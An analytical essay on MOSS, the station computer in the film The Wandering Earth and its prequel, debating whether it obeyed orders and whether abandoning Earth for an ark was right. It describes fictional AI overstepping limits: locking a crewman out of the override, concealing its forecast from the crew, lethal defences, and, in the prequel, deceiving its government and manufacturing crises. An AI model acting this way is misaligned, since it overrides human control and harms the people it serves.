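# MOSS in The Wandering Earth (2019): the station computer that chose to abandon Earth

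## The film, the 2000 story and what the station computer does

*The Wandering Earth* (流浪地球) is a Chinese science fiction film directed by Frant Gwo (Guo Fan), who loosely adapted it from a short story by the novelist Liu Cixin. It opened in China on 5 February 2019, the first day of the Chinese New Year, and earned 4.687 billion yuan ($694 million), almost all of it in China, according to Jiang (2026), in *‘Wandering Earth 3’ script keeps being revised amid China’s rapid tech progress*. A prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2*, followed in January 2023, and in August 2026 Gwo was still revising the script of a third film. One of the characters in the first film is MOSS, the computer that commands a space station guiding Earth on a journey to another star. MOSS judges that the planet is lost and prepares to leave with the means to start humanity again elsewhere. An astronaut on board, Liu Peiqiang,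 stops it. (In the prequel the computer is called 550W, which reads as MOSS upside down.)

In the film, the Sun is ageing far too fast. The opening narration, as transcribed in *Template:电影流浪地球TOP* on the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, says that the Sun will swallow Earth in a hundred years and that the solar system will be gone in three hundred. The world's nations form a United Earth Government, which decides to push the planet to a new home 4.2 light-years away. Its engineers build ten thousand engines, each eleven kilometres high with an underground city beneath it. The plan, called the Wandering Earth project, will take 2,500 years: five hundred to reach half a per cent of the speed of light, thirteen hundred to coast, and seven hundred to slow down.

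Engines along the equator must first stop Earth's rotation, and the tsunamis that follow cut the world's population by nearly half. The survivors live underground, in places that the government assigns by lottery and nobody may sell, lend or give away. On the surface the temperature is about 84 degrees below zero. The station, whose full name is the Navigation Platform International Space Station, keeps pace with the planet at a distance of 100,000 kilometres and provides early warning, navigation and communications. It took thirty years to build, and China alone selected 311 pilots and 709 mechanical engineers for it.

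Accounts of the film differ on when the main events happen. The official chronology reproduced on Moegirlpedia dates the Jupiter crisis to 24 April 2075. Ohio State University's *Introduction*, part of a teaching guide to the film, has the main plot begin in 2058, while SF Encyclopedia's *Wandering Earth, The* sets the action in 2061. The 2075 date fits the plot best, because 2058 is the year of the prologue, when Liu leaves his four-year-old son to join the station, and the crisis comes seventeen years later, just as he is due to go home.

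### The story and its two factions

Liu Cixin wrote the story in 1999, and the magazine *Science Fiction World* published it in July 2000. *The Making of The Wandering Earth* (Wang and Wang, 2022) quotes Gwo describing it as very short, a little more than 20,000 words, with a simple plot and a dramatic setting. Gwo kept the story's setting, including the engines, the underground cities, the world government and the voyage of a hundred generations, though the threat in the story is a helium flash, a sudden explosion of the Sun that would vaporise Earth. Holger Nahm's English translation, *The Wandering Earth* (Liu, 2013), follows one unnamed man from childhood to old age, through floods, meteor strikes and a civil war.

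Earth passes Jupiter in the story too. The planet fills the sky, and the people watching from the surface cannot believe they will escape. But the navigators' calculations are exact, and Jupiter's gravity throws Earth out of the solar system as planned. Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth (2019)* calls the film's collision course "pure invention by the film-makers". Gwo built his plot from a passage of about five paragraphs, partly because he liked the sight of a tiny Earth next to Jupiter.

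The 2000 story has no computer like MOSS. Supercomputers use a mathematical model to work out when the Sun will explode, robot nurses hold infants during an evacuation, and people wear computers on their wrists, but no machine commands anything or opposes anyone. The story does have an "Earth Navigation Platform", a name very close to that of the film's station, but it is a crowded forum inside a control centre on Earth, where the last 5,000 supporters of the government gather before they surrender.

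The story does contain a dispute, almost four hundred years old, about how humanity should leave. The Spaceship Faction wants to build ships and go, while the Earth Faction wants to take the planet along. Liu Cixin introduces the dispute through a fight among schoolchildren on a sea voyage. A boy called Tung, whose father is in prison for joining an insurgency against the government, shouts that the Earth Faction should be thrown into the sea. His teacher, Ms. Xing, answers him with his own science project, a sealed glass sphere about four inches across that holds water, algae, coral, bacteria and a shrimp. Tung had calculated that the algae would feed the shrimp and supply it with oxygen until it died of old age. After about a dozen days, the water is cloudy, the algae have rotted and the shrimp is dead.

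The children say the sphere was too small, and Ms. Xing agrees. She argues that even the largest ship anyone could build, one the size of Shanghai, would fail for the same reason. The nearest star with a usable planet is 850 light-years away, and at half a per cent of the speed of light the trip would take 170,000 years. A ship's biosphere would not last a tenth of that time. Tung objects that Earth accelerates so slowly that the Sun will explode before the planet is far enough away. Ms. Xing offers no calculation in reply, but tells the children that there is still time and that they must trust the government.

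In the story, the Earth Faction turns out to be right, but its members are killed for their position. Once Earth has passed Jupiter, people with amateur telescopes compare the Sun with images four centuries old and find no change. Probes confirm the result. Most of humanity concludes that the government invented the danger, and a rebellion breaks out. The rebels want to steer Earth back to its old orbit, not build ships. After they win, they remove the batteries from the heated suits of their 5,000 prisoners and leave them on the frozen ocean. Soon after the last prisoner dies, the Sun explodes. Liu Cixin sympathizes with the small group that held to a forecast when nearly everyone else had stopped believing it. In the film, MOSS makes the forecast, and Earth survives because people refuse to accept it.

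The film leaves out almost all of the story's quarrel. In a piece also called *The Wandering Earth*, which opened an online exchange among scholars about the film, Kalantzakos (2020) regretted that the adaptation had dropped the factions, the protests and the suspicion of a hoax. In a reply, Pascale Siegrist asked why the film has no human defenders of "Plan B". Leaving by ship is still possible in the film, but a computer argues for it instead.

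The film-makers wrote a history for the spaceship camp that explains where the computer came from. In the chronology on Moegirlpedia, a United Nations task force on the Sun splits in 2028 into supporters of ships and supporters of moving the planet. The United States backs ships until 2029, when hackers publish its plan and the public learns that only people with more than thirty million dollars can enter the draw for a ticket. Riots force Washington to drop the plan. The two camps fight on, in scientific papers and in the streets, until 2034, by which time only a few scientists still favour ships. Led by a Brazilian, Gilmar Dos Santos, they secretly continue research on long-distance spacecraft and artificial intelligence. In 2038 their program MOSS Origin passes the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The same group devises the ark plan, a backup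 that the United Nations approves in secret, under which the station would leave Earth and re-establish humanity on another planet.

### The crisis on the station

Earth is meant to swing past Jupiter and pick up speed from its gravity. As the planet approaches, MOSS reports a surge in Jupiter's pull. Earth has strayed 9.23 degrees from its path, and the risk of a collision has risen. MOSS sends its data to the United Earth Government. Engines then begin to fail, and in the announcements that Moegirlpedia transcribes, MOSS first counts 121 failures, then corrects the number to 1,112 and finally to 3,319. Earth has lost half its thrust and all of its steering, and it will hit Jupiter in 37 hours, 4 minutes and 12 seconds. The government announces that 4,771 engines have stopped, nearly half of those on the planet. It orders rescue teams everywhere to restart them within 36 hours, whatever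 it takes, for the sake of 3.5 billion people.

MOSS then switches the station to low power and puts the crew into hibernation, saying that the rescue on the ground needs all of the station's resources. Later, after more earthquakes and the loss of contact with Shanghai, it announces that it has finished assessing the damage, that the station will no longer fly alongside Earth, and that it is loading the evacuation procedure.

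MOSS had concluded long before that announcement that the rescue was bound to fail. By its own account, it worked out the whole outcome 0.42 seconds after the government's emergency plan began. It adds that the government also knew the rescue would fail and carried on regardless. So MOSS already expected failure when it put the crew into hibernation in the name of the rescue. Its public reason may still have been true, since the station did go on to map the terrain and provide communications for the teams below. But hibernation also removed the only people who could interfere with the departure.

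Liu Peiqiang discovers what MOSS is doing and breaks out of hibernation. Some shots show other astronauts trying to get free too, according to the fan-written site TV Tropes. MOSS wakes Liu's friend Makarov, a Russian cosmonaut, to stop him, but Makarov joins him instead. The two men head along the outside of the station towards the control room, and the station's automatic security system kills Makarov on the way. In TV Tropes' account, Makarov knows he cannot survive, so he gives Liu a last push towards the cabin and lets himself fall into space.

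Liu gets inside and tries to override the computer's decision to evacuate. The override fails, and the station continues to prepare for departure.

Reviewers' descriptions of this part of the plot are hard to reconcile with MOSS's announcements. Sino-Cinema describes Liu and Makarov as trying to keep both Earth and the station from falling into Jupiter, against a computer programmed to stop them. But the station is in no such danger, because it is already leaving. SF Encyclopedia mentions "malfunctioning AIs", which is also doubtful, because MOSS reports each step, gives its reasons and follows a plan that the film-makers' chronology dates to more than thirty years before the crisis.

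### The broadcast and the cargo

The rescue teams do most of what the government asked of them. When MOSS addresses the whole planet, it reports that 1.5 million rescuers have restarted 71 per cent of the propulsion engines and every one of the steering engines. It is not enough. Jupiter's pull now exceeds the output of all the engines together, and in three hours Earth will cross the Roche limit, the distance at which a large body's gravity begins to tear a smaller one apart. MOSS declares the Wandering Earth project a failure and announces the ark plan, which in the film is called 火种 ("kindling", or literally "fire seed"). It lists what the station has on board:

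- 300,000 fertilised human eggs in cold storage
- 100 million seeds of basic crops
- DNA maps of all known animals and plants
- a digital archive of the whole of human civilisation

A cargo like this answers part of Ms. Xing's argument in the story. Frozen eggs and seeds do not need a living biosphere during the voyage, so the fate of the shrimp is much weaker evidence against them than against a ship full of people. Her other point, that there may be no planet to land on, still applies. MOSS speaks of a new home 2,500 years away, the same travel time as Earth's, but the narrator says at the end of the film that nobody knows what sort of home the new sun will provide. The ark also leaves behind all 3.5 billion people alive on Earth, saving only its sleeping crew.

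The rest of the broadcast is a surprisingly tender farewell. MOSS calls the people of Earth heroes and tells them to go home, hug their parents, kiss their partners and children, and say goodbye in the seven days before the planet falls into Jupiter.

### Lighting Jupiter

Liu refuses to follow MOSS's instructions. His son, Liu Qi, now 21, is with a rescue team at an engine in Sulawesi, Indonesia, and has a last idea for saving Earth. Jupiter has begun to pull away Earth's air, so Earth's oxygen is mixing with Jupiter's hydrogen. If the team can ignite the mixture, the shock wave might push Earth clear. Li Yiyi, an engineer in the group, reconfigures the engine to shoot its plasma jet high enough to reach the gas, but the team is too weak to push the firing pin into place.

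Han Duoduo, Liu Qi's foster sister, contacts the station. MOSS doubts that the plan can work, but Liu persuades the United Earth Government to open its channels anyway. The team appeals for help to rescuers who have just heard a computer tell them to go home. According to TV Tropes, hundreds of them drive their trucks back to Sulawesi. With their help the engine fires, and teams elsewhere light several more, but the hydrogen still does not ignite.

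Liu decides to use the station to set it off. To take control from MOSS, he turns off the fire-extinguishing system in the control cabin and sets the computer alight with a bottle of Makarov's leftover vodka. He apologises to his son for breaking his promise to come home, and flies the station into the plasma jet. SF Encyclopedia says he lights Jupiter's atmosphere from a structure in orbit around the station, which does not match the fuller accounts of the ending. The explosion pushes Earth out of danger. Three years later the planet is still on its way to Alpha Centauri, and Liu Qi, Han Duoduo and Li Yiyi are working as truck operators.

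The blast also destroys the ark. Kalantzakos calls it a Noah's Ark and notes that the heroes give up the seeds, the embryos and the cultural record that might have been humanity's legacy. Liu could not unload any of it first. If the gas had failed to ignite or the shock wave had been too weak, Earth would have broken up with no backup plan left.

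## Did MOSS disobey or carry out its orders?

People who call MOSS a traitor can mean that it acted against the crew, against the government that set its rules, or against the interests of humanity. A computer can do one of these without the others, just as an officer may wrong his men by obeying a cruel order.

MOSS did act against the crew. It put them into hibernation without telling them that it already expected the rescue to fail, it locked Liu out of the controls, and the station's defences killed Makarov. In its favour, the sleeping crew were the only living people the ark would have carried away from Earth. But nobody asked them whether they wanted to go, and Liu had a son on the planet.

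Whether MOSS acted against humanity depends on how good its forecast was, and on how one weighs the people alive on Earth against those who might grow from the frozen eggs. Its orders can't settle that question, because if leaving was wrong, a government that ordered the station to leave was wrong too. Whether MOSS acted against the government is more a matter of fact, and depends on what the government had authorised and when.

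### What the government had approved

In the film-makers' chronology, the United Nations secretly approved the ark plan decades before the crisis. Moegirlpedia's copy of the chronology also lists a "biological backup" project to save living things, which started in 2030, the same year the UN publicly announced the Wandering Earth project. On screen, when Liu accuses MOSS of deserting, it denies the charge and says it is carrying out its orders.

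*Socio-political dynamics in the Science fiction genre in China* (Zanon, 2022), a University of Turin thesis, gives the most precise account of how MOSS treats Liu, describing shots from the film with their running times. At 1:09:20, Liu has no authorisation to use the station's machinery because he is trying to go against the government and the computer. About half a minute later, the reason is that he is violating the Wandering Earth Act, which is also the source of the government's orders to the astronauts. Another shot shows that the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France signed the Act. MOSS therefore claims no authority of its own when it stops Liu from helping Earth, but holds him to a law that human governments made.

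The order of events shows who could give commands at each point. The running times are Zanon's.

| When | What happens | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Decades earlier | The UN approves the ark plan in secret | Human governments |
| 34:09 | The astronauts hear the government's orders under the Act | The government, over both MOSS and the crew |
| After the engines fail | MOSS puts the crew into hibernation | MOSS runs the station alone, under the government |
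| 1:09:20 to 1:10:38 | MOSS refuses Liu access | MOSS, in the government's name |
| 1:15:18 | MOSS explains the ark to Liu | MOSS, which treats the ark plan as in force |
| Later | The government opens its channels to the Sulawesi team | The government, against MOSS's advice |
| The end | Liu burns MOSS and flies the station into the jet | Liu, by force |

MOSS explains the ark to Liu about five minutes of screen time after refusing him. By then he has already broken the law by resisting a plan whose purpose he didn't know. He also has no easy way to check what MOSS tells him about the government's wishes, because the crew's calls go through the computer. Early in the film, at 22:35, for example, MOSS connects him to the government.

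The departure also begins while the government's order to restart the engines still stands. MOSS loads the evacuation procedure before telling the planet that the Wandering Earth project has failed. This looks like disobedience, but the government may have wanted to attempt a rescue of the people on Earth while sending an ark away in case the rescue failed. MOSS is the only source for the claim that the government knew the rescue was hopeless, but the claim fits this explanation.

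By opening its channels, the government sides with Liu on continuing the rescue. MOSS has doubts but does not block the broadcast. Opening the channels does not cancel the ark plan, since the station could relay a call for help and then leave. MOSS would be openly disobeying only if it kept control of the station after an order to give up the ark plan.

### The case for an obedient machine

The argument that MOSS never disobeyed runs as follows:

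1. The highest human authority approved a plan for the station to leave if Earth could not be saved.
2. The same authority put MOSS in command of the station, which made MOSS responsible for carrying out the plan.
3. By MOSS's calculations, Earth could not be saved.
4. Liu could not cancel the plan, because he served under the same government and the same law.
5. The government had not cancelled it when MOSS began to act on it.
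6. MOSS therefore carried out its orders, and the person who broke them was Liu.

Sino-Cinema's summary of the plot fits this well. It has Liu breaking out of a hibernator that he "was ordered to lie in". (The same review also calls MOSS a "deadly computer", which is compatible with obedience.)

The argument is weakest in moving from the calculation to the departure. A government can approve a backup plan and still reserve the decision about when to use it. If it did, MOSS took over that decision, even if every figure was correct. The chronology gives some reason to care who decided. Gilmar Dos Santos, who led the group behind the MOSS Origin program, had published a paper in 2031 arguing that the Wandering Earth project could not succeed. The paper set off a long public quarrel among scientists, which the chronology calls the "despair debate". MOSS therefore descended from the work of a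 group whose leader expected the project to fail, and it had the job of reporting whether the project had failed. A careful government would have wanted a second opinion, although this history doesn't make MOSS's figures wrong.

Even if the whole argument holds, it shows that MOSS could take the station away, but not what MOSS could do to the people on board.

Putting the crew into hibernation is the easiest action to defend, because it is an ordinary use of equipment built for that purpose. Cancelling Liu's permissions is harder to justify. People build an override for cases where they and the computer disagree, and it gives the crew no real control if the computer can revoke it in those cases. Still, MOSS had a law to cite, and it could hardly have completed the plan with Liu at the controls wanting to stop it.

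Makarov's death is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that MOSS was following orders. The defences worked automatically, so MOSS may not have chosen to kill him. But MOSS commanded the station and had woken Makarov itself, so it should have known who was outside. The government's approval would cover his death only if it included permission to kill crew members who got in the way. Officials are unlikely to have secretly agreed to that long before Liu and Makarov joined the station. Approval of a plan normally covers only the ordinary steps needed to carry it out, which would not include killing colleagues.

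A defender of MOSS could blame the planners instead. They hid the ark from the people who would live on it, which made a fight likely once the plan took effect. They also installed defences that would attack a cosmonaut on his own station. On this view MOSS obeyed, and Makarov died because of bad orders. I think this is the best version of the argument that MOSS obeyed, but accepting it means giving up the idea that obedience made MOSS safe.

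Real AI developers now write rules for conflicts of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, revised in September 2025, ranks the company's own rules above instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. MOSS was right to refuse Liu under that ranking if the government really supported the ark plan. But the *Model Spec* also requires models to stay within a scope of autonomy that people have agreed to, which can include the side effects they will accept and the points at which the model must stop and ask. MOSS follows something like the ranking but shows no sign of having a limit on side effects, and Makarov dies as a result.

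### HAL 9000 and the missing villain

Travis Perry, who reviewed the film for the website Speculative Faith in May 2019, found MOSS "rather like HAL 9000", the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The essay *The Ignition of Species Being* notes that Gwo has acknowledged his admiration for Kubrick's film. Both computers know about a plan that officials have hidden from the working crew, and in both films an astronaut dies outside the ship. But HAL reports a fault that does not exist, kills three hibernating crew members by shutting off their life support, and turns on the other two after learning that they may disconnect it. MOSS keeps its sleepers alive and announces its departure to the whole planet. It hides much less than HAL does, mainly how early it gave up on the rescue, and it shows little interest in its own survival apart from the mission. Comparing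 MOSS with HAL therefore does little to explain MOSS's motives, but it is more useful for understanding the danger of giving a computer a secret to keep from its crew.

The novelist Peter Watts (2019), in *The Oxymoronic Earth*, called the film "a Hollywood blockbuster with no villains". This is at most weak evidence that MOSS carried out its orders. A mutinous MOSS would be an obvious villain, but Watts never mentions the computer. He was writing about the people, none of whom rebel or panic, and he compared the film's outlook to propaganda that teaches citizens to respect authority and do as they are told. His remark does show that a professional science fiction writer could watch the film twice and not count MOSS as an enemy, which would be hard to do with HAL.

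The obedient reading also counts against Watts's view of the film. If MOSS is following the law, then the hero breaks it, and the film rewards him for it. A reader called Mika made a similar point in the comments under the review, writing that some of the main characters disobey direct orders, though always for the good of the state or mankind. Ohio State University's teaching guide says that MOSS "must be eliminated for the earth to be saved", but this is compatible with the obedient reading, since a machine can be an obstacle while following orders.

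### What the prequel adds

*The Wandering Earth 2* makes MOSS far more sinister. Moegirlpedia's *流浪地球* describes three open storylines in the prequel, which follow Liu, the computer scientist Tu Hengyu and the diplomat Zhou Zhezhi, and a hidden fourth about MOSS.

The computer is now the latest in a series of quantum machines. Earlier models take over much of the construction on Earth and, according to a news report in the film, build 5,321 engines in fourteen years. The most powerful model, 550W, is built mainly to run the station. It also interviews Liu for his post there and provokes him into an outburst about his family in a stress test, so MOSS knows from the start how much his wife and son matter to him.

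Tu privately wants to use 550W to give his dead daughter, Yaya, a complete digital life. He has a two-minute recording of her consciousness and has worked out that the computer needs only 87 seconds to do this. He locks himself in with it and uploads the recording. The engines on the Moon then explode, and the Moon begins to fall towards Earth. Later, as Tu is about to drown in a flooded data centre in Beijing, he uploads a copy of his own mind. The copy finds Yaya inside the network, and together they restart the system that controls Earth's engines.

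Midway through the credits, 550W, now calling itself MOSS, confronts Tu's digital copy. It reveals that it had a part in the story's major crises, including the 2044 attack on the space elevator and the 2058 fall of the Moon. Its account also includes disasters that have not yet happened, such as the Jupiter crisis of the first film. MOSS now sees humanity as a threat and intends to destroy it, though it does not rule out people surviving in digital form under its control.

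This seriously weakens the case that MOSS was obedient. In the first film, the case for leaving rests on an emergency that MOSS appears only to report. If MOSS helped to cause that emergency, then following a government-approved plan for it was not obedience. The government would also have made its decisions using information from a machine that was working against it. Watts complained in 2019 that nobody in the film asks why Jupiter's gravity suddenly surges, or why the scientists failed to foresee it. He took this for bad physics, but after the prequel it also looks like a question someone on the station should have asked MOSS.

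*The Ignition of Species Being* offers a kinder explanation of MOSS's behaviour. It argues that MOSS has learned from history that humans cooperate only against an outside danger, so it manufactures one crisis after another to keep them from destroying themselves. One clue is that captions in the prequel announce disasters before they happen, as if MOSS had written them. The essay even suggests that the dying Sun may be a trick. If this is right, MOSS betrays the government by deceiving it, but does so to protect humanity. The captions are weak evidence, since film-makers often use them to build suspense. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with MOSS telling Tu that it intends to wipe humanity out.

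That intention is also hard to reconcile with the first film, in which MOSS tries to save the frozen eggs and bids Earth a tender farewell. MOSS might be saving the eggs to start again with humans it would control from birth, but nothing in the 2019 plot requires that explanation.

Gwo directed and co-wrote both films, so there is a strong case for treating the prequel as authoritative about their shared world. It is a much less reliable guide to what the first film meant, because MOSS's history changed between the two. In the older chronology, MOSS descends from the Dos Santos group's program, and the first Earth engines start up on 4 May 2039. In the prequel, MOSS grows out of the 550 series and Yaya's recording, and the engines have yet to undergo their first test in 2044. The film-makers would probably not have published the older chronology if they had already planned the prequel's story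 in 2019. A viewer in February 2019 could therefore reasonably conclude that MOSS had followed its orders, though the third film could change the evidence again.

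## Was MOSS right to give up on Earth?

A decision can be lawful and still be a mistake. Even if the United Earth Government had approved everything MOSS did, the station might have been leaving too early, or for something that was not worth the price. In the 2019 film, MOSS's case for going has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No rescue can save Earth.
2. The ark can carry humanity on to another planet.
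3. Using the station in a rescue would destroy the ark.
4. The station must therefore leave.

MOSS is certain of the first premise, and almost from the start it gives the rescue no chance of success. Events mostly support this judgment. Restarting the engines is not enough. The United Earth Government also admits defeat before Han Duoduo's appeal gets the teams moving again, as Laura Trajber Waisbich notes in Petrus Liu and Lisa Rofel's essay collection on the film (2020).

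The plan to light Jupiter from the ground, which MOSS had doubted, then fails too. The gas ignites only when Liu burns the station as well. MOSS was right about both plans that spared the ark but wrong about the one that destroyed it. A computer assigned to protect the ark may never have considered burning it. MOSS had good evidence that nobody could save both Earth and the ark, but that evidence doesn't settle which one to give up.

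The second premise is much shakier, since nobody knows what the ark would find at the end of its voyage.

The third premise becomes true only near the end. While the teams are restarting engines, the station can help them and still leave afterwards, provided it can still get clear of Jupiter. MOSS begins its departure during that period. It would see no value in waiting if it gave the rescue no chance at all, but a computer that allowed for some plan it had not yet thought of would have stayed as long as it safely could.

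### The bet in numbers

Once Liu needs the station to light the gas, only one of the two can survive, and the choice becomes a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the rescue works and *R* the value of saving Earth. Let *q* be the chance that the ark succeeds and *A* the value of the civilisation that grows from it. The rescue is the better bet when

*pR* > *qA*, or, dividing both sides by *R*, when *p* > *q* × (*A*/*R*).

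The table uses invented numbers, including an even chance that the ark succeeds (*q* = 0.5). It shows how high the rescue's chance of success must be to justify losing the ark.

| Value of the ark's civilisation (*A*) | Rescue is the better bet if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| The same as saving Earth | 50% |
| Half as much | 25% |
| A tenth as much | 5% |
| A hundredth as much | 0.5% |

Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. If both put the chance of rescue at 10 per cent, the one who values the ark's civilisation as much as Earth will send the ark away, and the one who values it a tenth as much will burn the ark.

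The film's own figures allow a cruder comparison. Earth has 3.5 billion living people and the ark has 300,000 fertilised eggs, so Earth has more than 11,000 people for each egg. If value depended only on those numbers, and the ark still had an even chance, a rescue with one chance in 23,000 would be good enough. Counting future generations changes the result completely. Over ten thousand years the ark's descendants might become as numerous as Earth's, which brings *A* back towards *R* and the threshold back towards 50 per cent. (Earth's value also needs a discount, since the planet still has some 2,500 years of travel ahead of it.)

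The formula also shows how much MOSS's argument depends on certainty. If *p* is exactly zero, *pR* is zero however precious Earth is, so an ark with any chance of success and any value is the better choice. If *p* is one in a thousand, the answer depends on how much a new civilisation is worth compared with the people alive now. MOSS can calculate orbits better than Liu can, but nothing suggests that it is better at judging their relative worth.

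### How Liu answers

Liu can reject the argument by denying either that the chance of rescue is as low as MOSS claims or that a civilisation without the people now living is worth much.

In *Sci-Fi, AI and the New Chinese Dream*, an essay on how China uses science fiction, Casale describes Liu's answer in terms of the first denial. In her account, MOSS "runs the numbers" and concludes that humanity can survive only if it gives up Earth and everyone on it. Liu sees a small chance of saving the planet, its people and the future of humanity, which Casale calls hope. But she also calls his goal illogical and "almost selfish", because he wants to save his children. This describes his values, so it also involves the second denial.

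For Liu's actions to make sense, he must think the rescue has some chance, because his request that the government open its channels would otherwise be pointless. He must also value the people on Earth far more than the people who might grow from the eggs. Otherwise, a small chance would not justify flying the ark into the plasma jet with nothing held in reserve.

Casale's contrast between calculation and hope fairly describes the scene, but it makes Liu sound less reasonable than he is. Someone who accepts a small chance of a very large good is still calculating. Hope that replaces any estimate is different. A fan review, Unobtainium13's *Wandering Earth (dir. by Frant Gwo)*, opens with a line from the film declaring that, whatever the outcome for human history, "we have decided to choose hope". The review credits the line to MOSS, which is doubtful, because MOSS argues against the rescue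 and the words fit the government much better when it sides with Liu. Whoever says it, a person who chooses hope whatever the outcome has no reason to stop at any odds, and could burn the ark even for one chance in a billion.

The way the rescue works is a better argument for hope. The Sulawesi engine fires only because other rescuers ignore MOSS's farewell and come back to help. According to TV Tropes, they prefer a chance of survival to accepting their fate. If they had gone home, the forecast would have come true partly because MOSS announced it. In the introduction to the 2020 essay collection, Petrus Liu discusses the critic Amir Khan's related argument that humanity in the film already has the technology it needs, and that the main danger is failing to muster the will to use it. If Khan is right, MOSS should have calculated two chances of survival, one if people go home and one if they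 come back to help.

### How much is an ark worth?

Johannes Kaminski's *Leaving Gaia behind* (2021), on the ethics of leaving Earth, contains support for both sides. It examines Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy and American novelist Neal Stephenson's *Seveneves*, and does not discuss this film. In both works, an elite escapes while nearly everyone else dies. Kaminski compares this with philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and into one. Foot thought the driver should choose the smaller harm. Kaminski writes that on a doomed planet it no longer matters who survives, as long as someone does.

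Under that principle, any surviving branch of humanity is good enough, so *A* equals *R*. MOSS is then right to leave unless the rescue is more likely to succeed than the ark.

The plot of the trilogy also supports MOSS's decision. World leaders ban a plan to escape by starship because nobody can decide who should go without provoking unrest and perhaps a world war. Centuries later the solar system is destroyed, and the ships prove to have been the only realistic hope. Two renegade crews escape and eventually find new places to live. The novelist whose story inspired *The Wandering Earth* therefore also wrote a story in which humanity loses almost everything because of humane objections to an ark.

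But the survivors in these books lose a great deal in escaping. Crews in both eat human flesh. A captain on trial in the trilogy argues that people who leave Earth for good stop being human, just as the first fish to live on land stopped being fish. Kaminski grants that sceptics may find this altered humanity hardly worth preserving.

MOSS's ark would avoid at least one cause of that collapse, since a sleeping crew and frozen eggs need little food on the way. But the cargo MOSS lists includes no artificial wombs, so unless the station has some that MOSS does not mention, women in the crew would have to carry the children after arrival. The ethicist Evie Kendal, discussing crews for a real survival mission in The Conversation, rejects any scheme that compels some survivors to populate the new community. She adds that many people would value equality and reproductive liberty, among other human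 values, above the survival of human biology, and that losing what makes the species unique would be a kind of extinction.

These are good reasons to set *A* below *R*, but not to set it at zero. Children who grew up on another planet with only an archive to connect them to Earth could still have lives worth living.

Gwo offers a reason to raise *R* instead. At a press event in Qingdao before the release, he said, "In our culture, we can never part with our love of the homeland." *Propaganda, Ratings Wars, and the Future of Chinese Sci-Fi* (RADII, 2019) connects his remark to the film's themes of family and going home, which Chinese audiences feel most strongly at New Year. The critic Zou Songlin, quoted in *Rising, Becoming, Overcoding* (de Kloet, 2022), a study of nationalism in the film, calls going home the core of Chinese culture and traces it to thousands of years of farming. If people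 love Earth itself, no number of descendants from the ark can make up for losing it.

This explains well why an audience would side with Liu, but it only weakly justifies what he does. The ark's fate concerns everyone on Earth, and an attachment particular to one culture could not justify deciding it for them all. De Kloet doubts that the attachment is particular to China. He points out that these family values would suit a Hollywood film just as well, and that Bruce Willis's character in *Armageddon* (1998) presumably wants to go home too. His objection to Zou strengthens the case for Liu, because a wish that most people share is a much better basis for a decision made for everyone.

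Huang Wenzheng, of the Center for China and Globalization, and the demographer He Yafu make a broader case for saving the living in *Sacrificing Half the World's People Undercuts 'The Wandering Earth's' Humanistic Message* (Caixin Global, 2019). They want the film to uphold a rule of doing everything possible not to give up a single life. They praise stories in which emotion wins over rationality, such as *The Martian*, where a crew launches a mission to save one stranded astronaut.

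Huang and He mainly criticize the lottery for places in the underground cities. They estimate that the world would have had nine billion people by 2075 and that disasters might have killed two billion. Since 3.5 billion live underground, the government must have abandoned another 3.5 billion or so. Huang and He would have let everyone in, even if the cities were overcrowded.

The op-ed does not discuss MOSS, but its complaint challenges the view that only a machine would make such a trade, since human officials had already left billions of people to die so that the rest could survive. The lottery kept half of the remaining population alive, though, while the ark would keep only a crew, so a viewer can consistently accept the lottery and reject the ark. Huang and He's rule is harder to apply on the station, where every choice means giving up somebody, or at least the people who might have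 come from the eggs.

### Does the ending prove MOSS wrong?

Earth survives, so MOSS's forecast was false. That one success refutes the claim that there was literally no chance. But if MOSS meant that the chance was very small, it may only have been unlucky, since one-in-a-hundred events do happen.

Even so, a success should change how much a viewer trusts the forecaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a viewer is 90 per cent sure that the chance of rescue is 1 per cent, and otherwise thinks it is 50 per cent. A rescue is fifty times as likely under the second estimate, so after seeing Earth saved, the viewer should be about 85 per cent confident in that estimate. The forecaster may still have been unlucky, but a wrong forecast is now the more likely explanation.

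None of this shows that Liu chose well. If the rescue had a 5 per cent chance and the ark was worth as much as Earth, he made a terrible bet and won. Gwo and his co-writers decided the outcome, and a New Year blockbuster was unlikely to end with the deaths of 3.5 billion people. The ending therefore doesn't show how often such a gamble would succeed.

### The line about human reason

MOSS's best-known remark is a complaint about human irrationality. RADII places it "at a crucial point in the film" and translates it as "Never raise your hopes when asking humans to be rational." De Kloet, quoting from the subtitled version, uses it as an epigraph: "It is unreasonable to expect humans to stay reasonable."

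The two versions differ in tone and slightly in meaning. RADII's is advice, and it suggests that an appeal to reason will usually fail. De Kloet's is a general judgement, and the word "stay" allows that people may be reasonable for a while before something makes them stop. It also makes the charge a small joke, since anyone who expects too much reason of people is being unreasonable too. De Kloet's version fits Liu better, because he served on the station for seventeen years before he rebelled. But the English wording is weak evidence. De Kloet cites a 2019 article by Lijun Li and Yali Liang about mistakes in the film's subtitles, and the difference between "rational" and "reasonable" may come from the translators.

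Both versions leave out what Liu is supposed to be unreasonable about. A person can be unreasonable by choosing a poor way to get what they want, but if they want something different from other people, a choice that looks foolish to others may be sensible.

If Liu wants the human species to survive by any route, MOSS can fairly accuse him of choosing bad means. He destroys a working ark for a plan that has already failed once, without good evidence that it is more likely to succeed than the ark. But if he wants to save his son and the other people alive on Earth, the accusation fails. The ark gives them no chance, so even a tiny chance of rescue is better. MOSS could then call him partial, as Casale nearly does, although 3.5 billion other people also need what he wants for his son.

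MOSS wanted humanity to survive, but it can be criticized for treating the loss of Earth as certain when there was still a way to prevent it.

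## What Chinese viewers and writers made of MOSS

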